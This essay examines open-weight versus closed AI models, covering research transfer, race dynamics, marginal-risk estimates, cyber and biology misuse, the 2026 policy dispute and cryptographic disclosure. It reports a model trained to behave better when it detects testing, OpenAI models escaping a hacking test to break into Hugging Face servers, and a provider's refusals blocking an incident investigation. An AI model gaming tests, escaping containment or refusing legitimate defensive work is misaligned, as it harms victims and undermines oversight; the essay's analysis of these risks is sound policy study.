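If the strongest models are closed, research on open ones is most useful when its results also hold for the closed ones. Research on whether models can detect injected concepts allows a partial check, because Anthropic did it first on Claude. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, showed this ability most clearly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) covers six open models with 1 to 26 billion weights, and all those with more than 1 billion did better than chance. On one test, accuracy in the Gemma family rose with size from about 85% to 95%.

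The details carried over less well from one model to another. The document that helped the 32-billion-weight Qwen model helped a larger Qwen model even more, but it cut a 70-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A researcher who had studied only Qwen would have given bad advice about Llama, and could have been just as wrong about a closed model.

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) found a similar mixture. Open models varied greatly in which harmful requests they accepted. One Mistral model always helped to design surveillance systems but helped with human trafficking in only 27% of cases. Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed the same pattern across subjects but complied less often overall. However, Bugaud reached the closed models through GitHub's coding assistant, which may have contributed to their lower rates.

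There is also evidence that researchers can develop a technique for controlling a small model and transfer it to larger ones. *Position* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers worked out a change to the internal activity of a model with about a billion weights, and it usually did nearly as well in larger models as a change made for them. The paper proposes that companies release small models to stand in for their large closed ones. But translating the change from one model to the other requires access to the internal activity of both. Outsiders could therefore develop such a technique on the small model, but the company would have to apply it to the large one.

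Open models may be poor substitutes for closed ones in research on how well safety training works, because many of them have had less of it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models for aligned behaviour. Closed models averaged 4.05 and open ones 3.41, and the nine lowest scorers were all open. But the open model gpt-oss-120b came seventh, so the gap probably depends more on how developers train their models than on whether they release the weights.

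Similar behaviour doesn't prove a similar cause. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) combines tests of closed models' behaviour with a study of the internal activity of Llama and Qwen. It acknowledges that confirming the same mechanism in Claude and GPT would require access to those models' internal activity.

### What safety research needs

Safety researchers have a particular reason to want access to a model's internal activity, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave better. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then made it act as if it were in normal use by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity, which a tester who can only send prompts can't do.

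A model's text alone is better at revealing a danger than at ruling one out. One harmful reply proves that the model can produce it, but many safe replies don't prove the model is safe, because it may have detected the test or the tester may have asked the wrong questions. Arguing that the strongest models are safe therefore requires evidence from inside those models, which the open weights of weaker models can't supply.

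Open models are still the best place to develop the methods. Other researchers can repeat the work, find its mistakes and try it on several models before a company or an invited tester applies it to a closed one. Fully open models also let researchers find out where a dangerous behaviour came from, as Xiao and Aranguri did. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, which helps them measure what a malicious user could do with it after the same fine-tuning.

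## How downloadable models changed the argument about risk

Criminals and safety researchers can both fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't prevent either from doing so. People in early debates about open AI hardly discussed this problem. They argued about whether researchers should share the algorithms for artificial general intelligence, which nobody had built and which might need little more than the right idea.

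### The case for open general AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made an early case for sharing at a workshop in 2008. *Open Source AI* compared the designers of superhuman machines to elected officials, because everyone would have to live with their decisions. People in that position are tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection is to let the public see what they are doing. Hibbard also doubted that anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly as it developed, and thought the next best thing was to have as many capable people as possible look for flaws in its design.

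He accepted that an open design might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful machines. But he argued that democratic governments had more resources than anyone else, so they could build better AI first and use it to stop the harmful kind. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments have good reason to keep secret. Leaders gain little from using a nuclear weapon, because it destroys wealth and loses them support, whereas a selfish group with a powerful AI could use it every day and grow stronger.

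Ben Goertzel, the founder of OpenCog, thought that openness would also produce a better system. In *Transparent AGI* (2016), a post on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, he argued that a diverse community would notice risks that a company with a product to sell would overlook. He conceded that a finished system might be safer with a small, trustworthy group, but he thought critics who worried about bad people getting hold of it were ignoring how openness would affect what people built. A trustworthy group might be right to hide general AI if it depended on one simple trick, he argued, but if it took years of work on many components, the secret would probably get out as staff changed jobs. Goertzel did not claim that his argument was conclusive, and OpenCog's own record is little evidence that open development leads to better general AI.

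### Alexander's objection to OpenAI's plan

When OpenAI's founders announced the organization in December 2015, they said they wanted everyone to have powerful AI, so that many good users could contain the occasional bad one. The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He describes a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first and works faster because testing takes time. The best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr Good and build a lead. But if Dr Good publishes each discovery, Dr Amoral can download the plans and skip the testing, so everyone ends up moving at the speed of the most careless developer.

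Alexander's argument assumed that powerful AI would be hard to control and that there would be a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to far beyond human ability too quickly for anyone to respond. If progress were slow and control easy, sharing would help prevent one company from gaining too much power. Alexander thought that governments could deal with an ordinary monopoly, and that this benefit was too small to justify a risk of extinction. In a January 2016 email quoted by Willison (2024), Ilya Sutskever accepted much the same argument about a hard takeoff.

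In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied that the first human-level AI would need more computing power than all but a few institutions had. He argued that a project of that size would be hard to hide, and that governments could find and stop it if the public demanded openness. He also asked how anyone would know that Dr Good really was good.

Hibbard was right about computing power, and progress has so far been more gradual than Alexander feared. Alexander's example of a hard takeoff was an AI that was as clever as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, but after years of visible progress by several competing companies. Gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a sudden jump later or make advanced AI easy to control.

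### How openness affects the leader's caution

Bostrom made the objection more general. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader who discovers a safety problem may then be unable to pause without losing the lead. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A leader with less than six months' advantage would have to choose between skipping the method and letting a less careful competitor go first. The same problem arises if the safe version of an AI is slower or less capable than the unsafe one.

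Openness also helps small groups. Suppose that building an advanced AI requires three key ideas, and that a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one in time. The researcher's chance of finding all three is 0.1%. A team of ten such researchers has a 65% chance of finding each idea and a 28% chance of finding all three, so it is nearly 280 times as likely to succeed. If others publish the first two ideas, the researcher's chance rises to 10% and the team's to 65%. This makes the lone researcher a serious and possibly careless competitor.

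Bostrom supported some kinds of openness. He thought developers should share safety techniques as long as this didn't reveal too much else. Outsiders might be especially useful in safety research, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, which they can test. Openness about goals could also help, since a company that expects to share in a competitor's success has less reason to cut corners. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might also intensify the race.

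Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

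Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The other team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1.

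| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

If the leader halves its advantage by publishing its methods, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Halving the enmity as well brings the chance back to 60%. This supports Bostrom's distinction between openness about methods, which shrinks the leader's advantage, and openness about goals, which may reduce the enmity.

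Knowing more about competitors can also make the race more dangerous. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. With two teams, the average chance of disaster is 67% if they know every team's capability and 50% if they know none, not even their own. With five teams, the chances are 83% and 80%.

None of these numbers is a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every precaution slows development and that the first AI built determines the whole outcome. They also leave out the possibility that publishing a safety technique lets every developer take precautions with less delay. Secrecy may not give a leading developer enough time to be careful. A six-month pause could erase the best closed models' lead over open-weight models, and the leading closed companies are probably even closer to one another.

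The case for secrecy also assumes that a leading developer would use its advantage to improve safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* scenario, was once more sympathetic to secrecy but changed his mind. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he argued that a company might hide its most capable systems from all but a small group while using them to speed up its own research. Few qualified people could then check whether the systems were safe, and the group might gain enormous power over everyone else.

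Kokotajlo's argument is a strong reason to tell outsiders what a system can do and why its developer thinks it is safe, but a much weaker reason to publish the algorithms or weights. A company could therefore act on the argument without giving competitors the methods that worried Bostrom.

### Using a model without being able to train the next one

By August 2026, when Alexander returned to the subject, companies were releasing finished models that had cost millions of dollars to train. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he and others had objected to OpenAI's original plan because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a leading laboratory. People who download a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it", which he finds less frightening.

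That is slightly too strong, because people can fine-tune a model, add adapters or distil it into a smaller one. But they can't train its successor without a large cluster like the one Marin used. Open weights still affect the race between developers somewhat, since a company can save money by building on another company's model. More immediately, they give a strong model to people who could never have trained one, including criminals.

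A developer can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). No government could force the withdrawal of an open-weight model once people around the world had copies. Its developer also can't see how people use it, block abusive users or make people install a safer version. Users who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards.

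Users also benefit from this permanence. Once customers have a model, the company can't raise its price, change it without their consent or forbid uses it dislikes. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compares the choice between open and closed models to one between being free yeomen, who owned their land, and being "corporate serfs". He thinks open weights probably won't last, but that their supporters should have the chance to prove him wrong.

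### Marginal risk

An open-weight model that can help with an attack doesn't necessarily make attacks more common, because attackers may have other tools that work just as well. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst identifies a specific threat, considers the existing risk and defences, and then asks what risk open models add and how easily people could defend against it.

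A simple version of the calculation is

marginal risk = A₁p₁H₁ − A₀p₀H₀,

where A is the number of attempted attacks, p is the share that succeed and H is the average harm from each success. The zeros stand for a world without the release and the ones for a world with it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into companies, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new open-weight model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the damage rises to $36 million, so the marginal risk is $16 million a year. But companies can use the model too. If it helps them find enough flaws to bring the success rate down to 1.5%, the damage falls to $18 million, and the release has made them slightly safer.

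The answer therefore depends on what the model can do, how quickly defenders act, and what the analyst compares the release with. If a similar model is already available, a new one adds little risk. But ten releases that each add a little can together add a lot, and no single developer would appear to have caused the change.

### Cyberattacks

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, is a useful test case because several groups have examined it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts it about four months behind closed models in cybersecurity, the same gap AISI found with its short tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have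 found it harder to get such help from them.

Comparisons of what models refuse to do are less favourable to GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks or biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated criminal purpose. The model seems to respond more to how a user describes a task than to the task itself.

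These refusals offer limited protection because people who run the model themselves can remove them. CAISI tested misuse only through prompts, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The scores also allow a rough estimate of what the release added. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, while CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released two months earlier, would solve 32%. A criminal who already had DeepSeek's model gained about seven percentage points on this test, while someone with no other access to strong AI gained much more. The scores don't measure how many additional attacks will happen, since attackers also need targets, time and a way to profit.

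Some evidence comes from real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Open models therefore contribute to the problem, but the illegal resale shows that some criminals also get access to models whose weights are private.

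A developer can give defenders a head start by delaying a release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners and then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic impose a more lasting restriction by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of security work.

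Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but many organisations take longer to install updates. The capability lag gives them more time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent as a chance for defenders to use the closed one and prepare. How much defenders gain depends on whether they can access the closed model and whether it will help them.

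### Biology

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested. The tests did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a user with correct answers would still need materials and laboratory skill. The results are evidence of weaker safeguards, but they don't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

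Rare disasters are also much harder to assess than common crimes. Suppose there are two serious attempts at a biological attack in a decade, each with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is 200 deaths. If releasing a model raises each chance to one in 1,000, the expected toll rises to 2,000, but there is still a 99.8% chance that neither attack succeeds. People could easily take a decade without a successful attack as proof that the release was safe.

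Alexander expects smaller attacks to provide a warning. In Astral Codex Ten he argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments would react strongly to the first deaths. Most past attacks by people outside governments killed nobody. He accepts the strongest objection, that attacks are so rare and AI improves so fast that nobody may attempt one between those two points. But he thinks AI would probably also make attempts more frequent, and that even if it didn't, hacking would alarm governments first.

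The case for waiting until harm appears before acting is more persuasive for hacking, where attacks happen every day and a government can watch the damage grow. For biology, it relies on a small disaster coming before a large one. The argument against waiting is even stronger for open weights, because after a first attack a government can order a company to change a closed model but can't recall an open one.

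### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most advanced models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into servers at Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with a leading commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM-5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, which guesses that the blocked model was Claude Fable 5.

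Closed providers have trouble telling defenders from attackers. Someone investigating a break-in may need to give a model malicious code and ask what it does, and an attacker might ask the same question. The provider has to judge who is asking from the text of the request or from what it knows about the customer. A victim with its own copy of a capable model doesn't have to persuade a provider that its request is legitimate, and can keep sensitive records on its own machines.

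The case shows that refusals can hinder defenders, which a comparison of refusal rates alone would miss. The refusals SaferAI found in Claude and the willingness it found in GLM-5.2 affect investigators as well as criminals. But the case doesn't prove that everyone should have the weights. A closed company could approve security teams in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic have started to do, although a victim that hadn't registered before an attack might lose time. Closed development also has its own dangers, since OpenAI's models caused the damage in the break-in without anyone releasing their weights.

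### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The same month, the success of Kimi K3 turned open weights into a political dispute in Washington. Some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had also weighed sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation. Startups that relied on cheap Chinese models objected first. On 22 July a trade group wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 of them, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*.

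Two days later, a group of larger companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter arguing that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices, preserve competition, and give customers control over their data. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses if they have the weights. It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create a few points of failure. The signatories want the government to fund shared computing and data, avoid "premature restrictions", and base protections on demonstrated harm.

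Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 first-day signatories to an open letter supporting open models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just described the two companies as allies on the issue. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

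Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a company statement on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but do little to stop criminals.

His main worry was that an authoritarian government, especially China's, might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without releasing its models. His second worry was misuse and loss of control. He thought open weights could carry more risk here because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He proposed tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale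 distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter's points about competition and customers' control, but he did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. As an example, he described a virus that an attacker might make quickly with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He wanted models to be tested before release to settle such questions.

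Both sides have commercial interests that match their arguments. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft earns money by hosting other companies' models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and AI Central notes that limits on chips and distillation would protect Anthropic's investment. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they don't show which claims are true.

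The practical disagreement is about when to act. Under the letter's proposal, the government would need evidence of actual harm before restricting a model, while Amodei wants evidence from tests before anyone can download it. Waiting has worked well for ordinary software because developers can fix most faults after release. But testing first is more sensible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, since the harm could be enormous and the release can't be undone.

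Requiring tests before release would be harder on open models than on closed ones. A company whose closed model fails a test can add a filter or limit who may use it. A developer of open weights has fewer options, because users can remove most safeguards. In his statement, Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make open-weight models safer, but he doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer can't release it, the rule would amount to a ban on the most capable open models. In August he told Fortune (2026) that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks.

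### American and Chinese policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to release open models, partly so that other countries would build on American technology. The success of Chinese models made that policy harder to maintain. In late July 2026, according to AI Central, the White House accused a Chinese startup of stealing capabilities from an American laboratory, and a sanctions bill advanced in Congress.

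A ban on Chinese models and a limit on dangerous ones would address different problems. Anthropic is right that criminals would ignore a rule for businesses. A ban on Chinese models would also leave an equally capable American model available for download. Sanctions over distillation punish a company for how it obtained its model's abilities, but do little about what people can do with the weights afterwards.

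China's government has also encouraged open release. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for support for open-source AI communities. A national safety framework published the following month warned that flaws in open models can spread to products built on them. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese company may hold back a model over safety concerns, though the delay applied to only one model and Z.ai still released the weights.

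Developers in both China and the United States kept releasing strong open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. A rule in one country would do little to prevent misuse if people could download a similar model from the other, which is why Amodei wants testing to be global. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it too.

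### Keeping dangerous findings secret

AI laboratories also have to decide whether to publish what their models discover. Cryptography is a difficult case because a few pages of mathematics may break a system that protects other people's secrets. An attacker would not need the weights of the model that found the weakness, and some attacks might need little computing power. Alexander's original worry that algorithms could leak applies to such a finding.

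Publishing an attack on a system does little harm if nobody relies on that system yet. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes an attack that Claude found on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publication removed a weak candidate without exposing any users.

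OpenAI and Anthropic later found weaknesses that they did not publish. They told the American government, and the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a *New York Times* report, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). On 5 December the companies responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

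*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argued for careful disclosure without slowing the research. She reasoned that nobody can assume a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others are likely to find the same weakness, a pause mainly delays the people who would repair it.

When security researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they commonly tell the people responsible for the software in private, allow time for a repair and then publish the details. This is harder in cryptography, because replacing a widely used method can take years and involve thousands of organisations. So many people have to know they must switch that the existence of a weakness can't stay secret. But they don't need to know how the attack works, so laboratories can warn them and withhold the details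 for a while.

How long secrecy lasts depends on how soon someone else can make the same discovery. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years, but if an AI model finds a weakness today, a competitor's model may be able to find it within months. People who hear that a weakness exists also learn where to look, as they did from the rumour about the Millennium problems. If open-weight models lag in cryptography by about as much as they do in cybersecurity, withholding the details can give organisations some time to switch to safer methods, but probably much less than many of them will need.
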